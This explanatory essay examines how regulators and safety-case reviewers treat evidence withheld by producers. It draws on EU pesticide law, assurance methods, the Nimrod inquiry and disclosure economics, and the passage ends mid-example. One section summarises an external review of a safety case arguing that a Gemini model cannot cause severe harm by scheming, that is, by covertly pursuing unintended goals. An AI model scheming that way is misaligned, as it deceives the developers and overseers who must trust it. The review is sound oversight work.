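# How safety cases handle evidence withheld by the party required to supply it

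## Why the producer holds the safety evidence

In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a new pesticide, a food additive or a large quantity of an industrial chemical must first give a public authority evidence about the product's safety. The company pays for the tests, picks the laboratory and sees the results first. Developers of advanced AI models similarly test their own models for dangerous abilities and largely decide what outsiders learn about the results.

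The reviewer depends for evidence on the producer, the party that stands to lose most from a bad result. When a result the reviewer needs does not arrive, regulators and outside evaluators can record the gap, draw an inference from it, judge the product by its chemical group, set a provisional limit, approve the product with conditions, order the producer to supply the data, or run the test themselves.

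### Safety cases and dossiers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product or system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and it later spread to aerospace, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Part of the impetus was a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, from which critics concluded that fixed design rules gave companies too little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole.

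*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an AI model. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope is release through an online interface to anyone with a free account. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test results, expert opinion and a report from outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper does not claim that such a case would be sound for a real model.

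In a safety case, the developer must supply test reports and explain why they are enough. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A missing test therefore weakens an identifiable step of the argument, which specialists call an assurance deficit, and the doubt counts against the developer. However, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases are effective, and that some critics think they give false assurance. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to assemble the argument at release, whereas engineers in older industries build it from first design through decommissioning. An argument assembled late is more likely to omit awkward findings from earlier stages.

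Food and chemical law works with a dossier, the file of studies that a producer must submit, and seldom uses the term "safety case". *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) describes the EU process for pesticides. The company submits its own assessments, summaries and detailed study reports. One member state evaluates the file with the help of a second. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then organises comments and an expert meeting and publishes its conclusions. Finally, the European Commission decides with the support of a qualified majority of member states.

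The comparison between dossier and safety case still holds, because in both a company claims that a product is safe for a stated use, supports the claim with tests, and submits it to a reviewer who did not run them. The main difference is that legislators have largely settled in advance which studies matter in a dossier and what follows from them, whereas whoever writes a safety case has to make that argument afresh. A reviewer can therefore spot a missing study in a dossier by checking it against the legal list, but has to work out from a safety case's argument which evidence ought to be there.

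### Why the duty falls on the producer

Legally, the producer holds the safety evidence because it bears the burden of proof. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which reformed risk assessment in the food chain, rests on the premise that people, animals and the environment are better protected when the applicant must prove a product safe before sale than when authorities must prove it unsafe to ban it. Who bears the burden matters most when data are missing. The product stays on the market if the authority must prove harm, but a producer that must prove safety can't sell it and so has a reason to run the test.

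Cost is another reason the producer holds the evidence. In a developmental neurotoxicity study, which looks for damage to the developing brain, a laboratory doses groups of female rats daily through pregnancy and nursing, then examines the brains and behaviour of their offspring. Mie and Rudén list the high expense and the number of animals among the method's limitations. The company that expects to earn money from the product currently pays for the study. The European Commission can have studies done at public expense to verify evidence, but only in exceptional circumstances of serious controversy or conflicting results.

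The producer also knows more about the product than outsiders do, especially in AI. Developers know what data they used for training, what safety problems arose along the way and how the model performed on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of this remains undisclosed. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of advantage that developers have over anyone asking them for proof, including the model itself, its data, internal documentation, logs of use, computing power and software tools. An independent laboratory that can buy a pesticide and feed it to rats cannot afford to train its own copy of a leading AI model.

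*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a developer uses models only in-house, regulators cannot even find out independently which systems exist or what they can do. Regulators may also be unable to establish jurisdiction, because they need facts such as the amount of training compute to do so and cannot compel the developer to disclose them until they have jurisdiction.

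*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds the same reasoning in many proposals for regulating AI: providers know more about their models than regulators do, so they should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance. Its main theorem identifies which regulations can work this way. For the rest, regulators face trade-offs that shifting the burden of proof does not remove.

This arrangement risks biased evidence because a company whose revenue depends on the outcome controls much of the design, conduct and reporting of the tests. Mie and Rudén observe that in the EU pesticide system, some companies use their own facilities, but most hire an outside laboratory that performs the study, interprets the data and writes the report. By law, the system relies on trust that companies will act responsibly. A company can bias the evidence without falsifying data, for example by running three sound studies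 and submitting only the two reassuring ones. Both reports would be accurate, but the file as a whole would mislead the authority.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks studies against standard test guidelines, audits laboratories and requires companies to submit raw data so it can verify the results. These safeguards test the quality of submitted studies but do much less to address withheld ones. Mie and Rudén go further, proposing that authorities, rather than companies, commission future studies. The EU has so far left that responsibility with industry and added checks.

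### How four laws frame the duty

EU food law requires applicants to submit studies, including tests, that demonstrate a product's safety, and in some cases its efficacy, before the product goes on the market.

*Article 5* of REACH, the EU's general chemicals law (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006), is headed "No data, no market". It bars companies from making or selling a substance in the EU unless they have registered it, where the law requires this, by submitting a dossier. *No data, no market* (2023), by ClientEarth, an environmental law group that campaigns for stricter rules, argues that the principle failed in practice, partly because the information requirements did not cover all substances. The European Chemicals Agency can also find a dossier inadequate when it checks compliance after registration.

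Under US pesticide law, the applicant must show whether using the pesticide as labeled will cause unreasonable adverse effects on health or the environment. The EPA states that the applicant "has the burden of supporting its registration". The burden continues after approval. The D.C. Circuit (1976), a federal appeals court, held that it rests "at all times on the applicant and registrant". Whoever proposes to suspend a pesticide must first present an affirmative case, but the agency does not have to establish that the product is unsafe.

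The EU AI Act is looser and does not require anyone to approve a general-purpose model before release. Under *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, the developer must document the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and must supply this documentation to the authorities "upon request". A voluntary code of practice adds commitments for developers of the most advanced models. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, commits signatories to send the European AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This comes close to a safety case, but a developer that does not sign the code can show compliance with the Act in another way.

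### Four situations that look alike

The phrase "missing data" covers several situations that call for different responses.

In the simplest case, nobody has run the study, so the producer has no result to withhold. EU pesticide rules do not generally require a developmental neurotoxicity test, but authorities may require one when other findings, or the way the substance acts, point to a risk. A 2020 estimate put the number of chemicals tested under the standard guidelines at about 165. When there is no study, the reviewer has to decide whether the question is important enough to justify a new test, and what to assume until the results come in.

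Evidence is withheld in the strict sense when a company has run a study but the reviewer does not have it. Mie and Rudén examined 35 developmental neurotoxicity studies that companies had submitted to the EPA and found that 9 were missing from the corresponding EU dossiers. EU law requires companies to report every study they have performed, including those they had no duty to perform, or at least to justify leaving one out. The reviewer can demand the existing report, which is far quicker than ordering a test, and ask why it was missing.

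A study may be described as "withheld" even when the reason it was not submitted is unknown. The 2016 renewal dossier for the insecticide abamectin came from a group of companies that did not include Syngenta, which had sponsored the missing study. However, Syngenta had not submitted the study in the earlier approval round either. When the applicant was not the sponsor, Mie and Rudén could not determine whether the sponsor had failed to inform the applicant or the applicant had failed to pass the study on.

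A reviewer can also have a study that is unusable. The measurements of brain structure in the first abamectin study, from 2005, were unreliable, and the study was repeated in 2007. In such cases the reviewer has to identify the flaw and then seek the raw data, a new analysis or a second study. It makes sense to try the raw data first, since a repeat uses another set of animals. This gap is easy to overlook because the study counts as present on a checklist.

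Finally, the reviewer may have the evidence while the public does not. The AI Office, for example, receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and treats it as confidential. When the reviewer already has the data, a new test would be pointless, but outsiders have no chance to find errors that the reviewer missed.

Roche, the maker of the influenza drug Tamiflu, kept some trial data from independent analysts for several years. Mie and Rudén recount that once the analysts could include those data, the evidence no longer supported the claim that the drug reduced the risk of serious complications. The remedy in such cases is to publish the data or give independent experts access to them. The EU chose publication for food-chain studies in a 2019 regulation, which requires EFSA to publish industry studies at the start of an assessment. The regulation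 followed a citizens' initiative against the weedkiller glyphosate, and Ní Chearnaigh (2021) describes it as a result of that pressure.

### Legitimate reasons for holding data back

Producers have legally recognised grounds for confidentiality, including trade secrets. EU food law generally protects details of the manufacturing process if the applicant shows that disclosure could do significant commercial harm. The details lose this protection only in exceptional circumstances, such as when authorities identify an urgent need to protect health.

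Another reason is the cost of the studies. If a rival could use a published report to obtain its own approval, the company that paid for the work would be subsidising a competitor. Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, argues that no company should gain market access through another's data without proving it has the right to refer to them, but it supports a mechanism to help authorities reuse industry data. The European Union addressed part of the problem in REACH through data-sharing forums, in which companies may receive financial compensation for the studies they hold.

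AI developers also cite security as a reason to withhold evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that protecting intellectual property, keeping a competitive advantage and making models more secure are legitimate reasons to limit what companies disclose about training data. Security can also be a reason to withhold test results, since a full record of how testers defeated a model's safeguards would help others do the same.

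EU law calls for companies and authorities to replace, reduce or refine animal tests and to avoid duplicating them where possible. This can be a good reason not to run a study, but it is a poor reason to withhold an existing one, because a regulator who does not know about it may order the same experiment again.

Most of these reasons concern competitors and the public, and they are much weaker grounds for withholding evidence from a regulator. An applicant in the EU food system gives its data to EFSA, which then rules on requests for confidentiality. The AI Act likewise requires authorities to keep confidential the information they obtain from developers, including trade secrets. The reasons are stronger grounds for withholding evidence from an outside evaluator that has no comparable statutory duty and must rely on a contract to reassure the developer.

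## How a safety case records a missing item and what closes it

A reviewer who is missing a result has to record the gap where it can affect the decision. Safety engineers do this routinely, since nobody knows everything about a system and the conditions in which people will use it.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "the system is acceptably safe to operate", and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out a strict form of this method for systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants. Claims are statements about the system or how its makers built it. Evidence means observations, measurements or experiments. The argument is the series of reasoning steps from the evidence to the top claim, each with a written justification.

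In the method Bloomfield and Rushby call Assurance 2.0, every step must be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This usually requires a side-claim explaining why the sub-claims are enough. In an argument that deals with hazards one at a time, the side-claim is that all the hazards have been found. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on deductive steps because when sub-claims only suggest a conclusion, a sub-claim may be missing, and its absence may hide a safety flaw.

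Safety cases also separate what a test measured from what people want to conclude from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. It had counted bullet holes only on planes that returned, which had 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, even though the fuselage had more holes, because he concluded that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. The measurements were accurate, but the table of bullet holes did not show that any planes were missing. A selective dossier likewise does not show that a study has been omitted.

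### Marking the gap

The simplest way to record a missing item is to mark the claim it would support as undeveloped, meaning that nothing sits beneath it yet. Assurance 2.0 rates such a claim "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The mark shows that work remains, but not why the item is missing or how much it matters.

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence, not just a missing test. They want engineers to discuss these gaps in a confidence argument, separate from the safety argument. The safety argument then contains only claims about the system and its hazards, while the confidence argument explains why anyone should believe them. A single document that has to show both that a system is safe and that its evidence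 is trustworthy tends to grow long and rambling, and readers overlook what is missing.

Labels called assurance claim points tie the two together. Engineers place them on three kinds of link:

- Between a claim and its sub-claims, where the authors must justify the inference.
- Between the argument and its context, such as a list of hazards, where they must show that the list is appropriate and trustworthy.
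- Between a claim and its evidence, where they must show that the evidence is adequate and sound.

Suppose the safety argument uses stress tests to show that a component tolerates its operating forces. The confidence argument must then show that this type of testing is good enough and that the testers followed the procedure, list the remaining uncertainties, and explain why they are too small to cause concern. If the producer supplies only a one-line summary of the tests, the safety argument can look complete even though the confidence argument for those tests is missing.

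Hawkins and colleagues call these gaps in evidence "blind spots" because the missing evidence could support or contradict the claim. If nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, they advise considering how likely an analysis would be to find one. If the producer has already run the analysis but withheld the results, that may affect the estimate.

A defeater is a more specific mark because it attaches a doubt to a particular part of the argument. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can begin with a vague suspicion, then either dismiss it or sharpen it into a claim such as "the justification for this step is inadequate". Investigators then build a small argument for or against the defeater. If they refute it, the main argument stands. If they confirm it, the authors must either revise the case, and possibly the system, or judge the flaw insignificant and accept it openly.

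Until then the affected claim is unsupported, but not false. If a car's brake test is missing, there are no grounds for saying that the brakes work, but the missing test doesn't prove that they fail. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same rule further up the argument. Even a false sub-claim only leaves its parent claim unsupported, because the parent might still be true for some other reason.

A residual doubt is a defeater that the authors have decided to live with. For each one, they must consider how likely they are to be wrong in treating it as minor, and the worst that could follow. Bloomfield and Rushby grade the resulting risks:

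- **Significant:** the single doubt exceeds the threshold for concern, so the authors have to eliminate or mitigate it.
- **Minor:** it falls below the threshold alone, but many like it might exceed the threshold together. Ten might be acceptable and a hundred not.
- **Manageable:** a group of minor risks whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- **Negligible:** even many doubts of the same kind pose too little risk to matter, as with warnings about programming style.

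A reviewer can rarely assign one of the lower grades to a withheld test result for a dangerous ability, because the reviewer would have to show that the worst plausible result is tolerable without having seen the actual result.

### Four responses and their records

The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* lists four ways to deal with a deficit: change the system's design or requirements, restrict its operation, generate the missing information, or accept the risk. It does not prescribe a record for each. A sound starting point is the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, the British procedure for tracking hazards in military equipment. Under this procedure, staff close and mark an entry that no longer applies, but do not delete it, and they keep the log for the system's whole life. The details below are based on what a later reviewer would need to check.

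If a developer closes a missing item by changing the design, the safety case should include a description of the old and new versions, an explanation of why the missing result no longer matters, and new results for any tests the change could affect. Otherwise the change may have removed a known gap in the evidence but created another that nobody has noticed.

The record of a restriction should state the exact limit, who enforces it and what evidence would justify lifting it. York's guidance allows for easing restrictions as people learn more from operating the system. A restriction narrows the claim, for example from "safe for the public" to "safe for trained staff". It closes the gap only if the producer accepts the narrower claim. If the producer still wants to sell to the public, the gap stays open and the restriction is interim.

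Supplying the missing information may mean running a new test or, if the evidence was withheld, only handing over a report. The record should contain the full report, the version tested, the name of the tester, and the reviewer's judgement of the result.

Accepting the risk changes neither the system nor the evidence, so it is the easiest response to abuse. The record needs to name someone with authority to accept the risk and give the worst case that person considered, their reasons, and a date for reviewing the decision. Acceptance is especially awkward when evidence is withheld, because the producer may know the size of the risk while the person accepting it does not.

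### An illustrative entry for an AI model

The following example is invented. A developer wants to release an AI model to the public and claims that its safeguards stop users from obtaining serious help with biological weapons. The case rests on three sub-claims:

1. The version on release is the version that the developer tested.
2. The safeguards block direct requests for dangerous help.
3. The safeguards also hold against people who persistently try to get around them.

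The developer has supplied full reports for the first two. For the third, it says it ran an evaluation and the safeguards held, but it has not shared the report.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Missing item | Full report of the evaluation with persistent attackers |
| Claim affected | Sub-claim 3, and through it the top claim |
| Who holds the evidence | The developer's safeguards team |
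| Reason given | The report describes successful methods of attack |
| Opened and due | Opened 7 December 2026; due 15 January 2027 |
| Interim restriction | Access for vetted research laboratories only |
| Closing test | The reviewer has the full report, confirms that it covers the release version, and finds at most 2 successful attacks in 400 attempts |
| If the date passes | The restriction stays and the developer withdraws the claim about public release |
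| Responsible for the entry | A named reviewer |

The missing item is closed only when the report arrives and shows no more than 2 successful attacks in 400 attempts. The reviewer sets this limit before seeing the report, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. If the report shows 30 successful attacks, the evidence is no longer missing, but it confirms the defeater. The developer then has to improve the safeguards or give up public release.

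A reviewer can also estimate how much the gap costs in confidence. Suppose the reviewer is 0.99 confident in sub-claim 1 and 0.98 in sub-claim 2, but only 0.80 in sub-claim 3, which rests on the developer's word. The doubt in each is one minus the confidence:

total doubt ≤ 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.23

confidence in the top claim ≥ 1 − 0.23 = 0.77

If all three sub-claims are true, the top claim is true, so the chance that the top claim is false is at most the sum of the sub-claims' chances of being false, however the doubts are related. The withheld report accounts for 0.20 of the 0.23 total doubt. If a good report raised confidence in sub-claim 3 to 0.98, total doubt would fall to 0.05 and confidence in the top claim would be at least 0.95.

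The calculation assumes complete confidence that the three sub-claims are enough to establish the parent claim. If the reviewer were only 0.95 confident in that side-claim, the total doubt would rise to 0.28. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a less cautious method, which multiplies the confidences in the three sub-claims and gives about 0.776. This method requires the reviewer to judge each sub-claim assuming the others are true.

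### The objection to numerical confidence

These figures look more precise than they are, because the 0.80 is one person's judgement about an evaluation that person hasn't seen. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. By making small changes to the inventors' own examples, they showed that all 12 methods could give implausible results.

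Deleting a weak branch raises the score under the sum of doubts, which is particularly troublesome when evidence is withheld. If the developer in the example dropped sub-claim 3, total doubt would fall from 0.23 to 0.03 and confidence would appear to rise from 0.77 to 0.97, even though the developer had not answered the question that sub-claim raised.

Bloomfield and Rushby defend the method by saying that reviewers must check the logic before they calculate anything. Without sub-claim 3, the argument no longer shows that the safeguards resist determined users, so it fails the logical check and its score is irrelevant. By the same rule, a score for a case with an open defeater can only be exploratory. They add that the absolute scores mean little and that the method is for comparing arguments, or parts of one. In August 2025 they stopped recommending either the sum or the product for general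 use, because newer methods take account of why the sub-claims support their parent claim.

A reviewer can still use the arithmetic to decide which missing report to chase first, but a score above some threshold is a poor reason to approve a product.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking or overflowing fuel had reached a hot-air duct in a compartment with no fire-suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

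The aircraft had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books).

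The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, issued by the Military Aviation Authority, the UK regulator for military flying, gives 40% and "over 30%". These percentages should not be added because the two groups overlap. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, was in both. Many entries had only a vague recommendation for further work, so nobody could tell when the hazard was closed.

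At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task properly and that they could sign it off. The review found that the company deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open and unclassified. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

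The customer and its adviser could have discovered the problem. The review criticised the project team for not reading BAE Systems' reports carefully, and QinetiQ for signing off the work without reading any of them. QinetiQ had also sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting. The Military Aviation Authority notes that people could access the full safety case from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed.

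The project team then dealt with the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In the terms of York's guidance, the team accepted the risk, but the review called its grounds manifestly inadequate. The safety case put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours, but service records showed 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

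In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, accepted full responsibility for them, apologised unreservedly and said it had already made improvements. The statement does not address the finding that the company had deliberately kept the scale of the open hazards from its customer. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes another statement by the company, that the cause of the crash "will never finally be determined". QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report and promised to learn from it.

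BAE Systems had some basis for its point about the cause, since most of the wreckage disappeared and the review could identify only the most probable source of the fuel. But the review identified the duct as the ignition source with certainty. Uncertainty about the leak also doesn't affect whether the company should have told its customer that 40% of the hazards were open. Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the government's project team, told the inquest that mistakes were made in the hazard assessment.

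Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable, but recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", because the people who wrote the Nimrod case had assumed that the aircraft was safe and looked for documents to confirm it. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also endorsed a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly about diagrams in which a box contains the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and a reference to the hazard log. Anyone who followed such a reference for Nimrod would have found that many hazards had not been acceptably mitigated.

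### Reviewing an AI safety case from outside

Nimrod's independent adviser had reports that it did not read. In 2026, the reviewers of an AI model's safety case read everything they could get, but the developer had published only part of what they needed.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified the intent of the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

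The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns, before group discussion could narrow them. They then analysed its scope and logic, drew their own model of the system, and worked out several ways the AI model might cause severe harm. To find defeaters, two members each took one branch of the argument, went through every element and criticised the other's findings. They attached the resulting list to DeepMind's argument. The team also searched for counter-examples and developed three arguments against the case.

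DeepMind's argument depended on the premise that a misaligned model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. The reviewers countered with the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which involved no concealment but crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other main example, a trading error at Knight Capital, is weaker because the loss of about $460 million falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

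The reviewers had to set that threshold because DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm. The paper also lacked a model of the system, so they could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. It did not include the engineering documents that normally support a safety case, such as those identifying hazards and deriving safety requirements, and the reviewers did not know whether DeepMind had them. These omissions were data gaps, but nobody outside the company could tell whether they were also withheld evidence.

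Barrett and colleagues filled several of these gaps with their own assumptions and analyses. This let the review continue, but a developer can answer that the reviewers criticised a claim it never made. They recommend that reviewers do their own risk analysis even when the developer supplies one, and compare the two. They also want the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because it relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to improve. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually open about some of the case's possible defeaters.

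Reviewers need to prioritize a long list of defeaters. They can use the risk grades in Assurance 2.0, but these depend on knowing the possible consequences. Barrett and colleagues used a scheme from car safety to judge how critical the whole case was, based on the severity of the harm, exposure to it and the ability to control it. They provisionally rated its criticality high, partly because they could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few DeepMind teams or all of Google. A reviewer could apply the same three factors to each defeater and start with those that might conceal severe, widespread and hard-to-control harm.

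The team also tried to measure how strongly each piece of evidence supported its claim. One such measure, due to the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares confidence in a claim C before and after seeing evidence E:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

If a reviewer's confidence moves from 0.5 to 0.9, the result is about 0.26 in base-10 logarithms, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm. A high final confidence is not enough, because the reviewer may have been almost as confident before reading the report. The two members of Barrett and colleagues' team who did this found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the numbers were not directly useful. They suggest trying it if time permits.

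## What a reviewer can infer when a producer stays silent

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the missing engineering documents existed. Under Assurance 2.0, a reviewer would treat any claim that depended on them as unsupported, but not as false. Since 1981 economists have argued that a reviewer can sometimes go further and treat a producer's silence as evidence that its result was bad.

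### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can give the exact number, state a minimum or leave the box unlabelled, but cannot lie. A seller with three apples could truthfully have written "at least three" and charged more, so buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Since buyers assume the worst, the seller does best by disclosing the true number.

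Economists call this process unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or more disclose their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by disclosing too. The average among the silent then drops to 2.45, so students above 2.45 gain by disclosing, and the next average is about 2.2. This continues until only a student with a 2.0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

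*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) applies the argument to a regulated firm that chooses what to show its regulator. If the regulator can detect that something is missing, its best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the firm's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considers a decision-maker who can take in only some of the data. A firm that has three results but can show only two will show the best two, so the decision-maker should assume that the third is no better than the worse of those. A regulator that receives two reassuring studies could make the same assumption about a third, provided it knows that the company ran three.

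### What the argument assumes

The conclusion depends on several conditions, and regulators often work without one or more of them:

- The producer has the result, and the reviewer knows that it does.
- The producer cannot lie, because the reviewer can verify whatever it discloses.
- Disclosure costs the producer nothing.
- The producer wants the reviewer to think well of the product and knows which results would have that effect.
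- The reviewer draws the sceptical conclusion and acts on it.

A drawback to disclosing can be enough to stop the unravelling. In Smith's example, suppose that a student who discloses a grade loses the equivalent of 0.3 grade points. Students below 2.6 then stay silent, and their average is 2.3. A student with 2.5 would gain only 0.2 by disclosing, less than the 0.3 lost. For a producer, the drawback might be revealing a trade secret or a study that a competitor could use. A reviewer who ignored such drawbacks would assume that every silent student had a 2.0.

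The fourth condition can also fail. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns firms that are unsure what their audience wants to hear. This uncertainty matters less in safety regulation, because a producer can usually tell that evidence of harm will count against it.

Grossman concluded that if disclosure is free, the law need not compel it, since buyers' suspicion already pushes sellers to disclose. He also warned that a broad duty to disclose can lead sellers to protect themselves from lawsuits by releasing so much irrelevant material that buyers cannot find what matters. However, he acknowledged that his argument fails when disclosure is costly and urged "extreme caution" about the policy conclusion. His model also leaves out a safety reviewer's most common difficulty, which is not knowing whether the producer has a result at all.

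### When the study may not exist

Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firms' future earnings. In one of his explanations, as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one of them. Investors value every silent firm lower, but not by as much as the bad news would justify.

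A calculation shows how much this weakens the inference. Suppose that 10% of products are harmful, that a test always identifies them correctly, and that harmful products are as likely as safe ones to have been tested. Suppose also that producers disclose every good result and no bad ones.

Out of 1,000 products, 100 are harmful and 900 are safe. If 80% of producers have run the test, 720 safe products have good results, which their producers disclose. The other 180 safe products are untested, so their producers are silent. All 100 harmful products are also silent, 80 because the producer is hiding a bad result and 20 because nobody has tested them. The chance that a silent product is harmful is therefore 100 out of 280, or about 36%. In general, if h is the share of harmful products and t the share tested:

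P(harmful | silent) = h / [h + (1 − h)(1 − t)]

| Share of producers that have tested | Chance that a silent product is harmful | Share of silent producers hiding a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 2% |
| 80% | 36% | 29% |
| 95% | 69% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When few producers test, silence barely changes the original estimate of 10%. When 80% have tested, a reviewer could reasonably treat a silent product as more than three times as risky as average, but would be wrong about seven times in ten if it accused the producer of withholding a result.

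Legitimate secrecy weakens the inference in the same way. Suppose every producer has tested, but a fifth of those with good results withhold them to protect trade secrets. The silent producers again include 180 with safe products, so the chance of harm is 36% instead of 100%. If some producers disclose bad results, silence is even weaker evidence of harm. Smith notes that managers often release bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits.

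A lack of testing may itself be a sign of risk. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that firms may have suspicions about a product before they test it. If firms avoid testing when they expect bad results, an untested product is riskier than average, and the 10% starting figure is too low for it.

The most useful thing a reviewer can learn is whether the silent producer has run the study. In the example, the product is certain to be harmful if the producer is known to have tested it, and has a 10% chance of being harmful if the producer is known not to have tested it, whatever other producers have done. This is one reason for rules that require companies to notify the authority before a study begins. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know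 whether the firm has received information.

### Do people read silence sceptically enough?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. A sender privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Receivers knew that every sender had seen a number, so Dye's difficulty did not arise.

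Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. If unravelling had been complete, they would have reported every number from 2 to 5, and receivers would have taken silence to mean 1. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. A sender with a 2 gains by staying silent whenever the receiver would respond by guessing more than 2, and senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was strongly related to the guesses they expected, and their expectations were accurate on average.

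Professional regulators have more training than players in laboratory experiments and can ask questions, so they may not make an error of the same size. But they get little of the quick, repeated feedback that would correct it. If an authority approves a product without a study, it may not learn for years what the study would have shown, if it ever does. A written rule on how to treat a missing result is therefore safer than relying on each reviewer's suspicion.

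### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring producers to disclose every result they have is the obvious remedy, but it gives them less reason to seek information than if they could keep it to themselves. Polinsky and Shavell credit this point to Joseph Farrell (1986) and Shavell's own earlier work (1994). A firm that runs a test risks only the cost of the test if it can withhold a bad result, but it also risks its sales if it must publish.

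An invented example based on their model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a product known to be safe earns its producer 100, one known to be harmful earns nothing, and one with a chance r of being harmful earns 100(1 − r)². As before, 10% of products are harmful.

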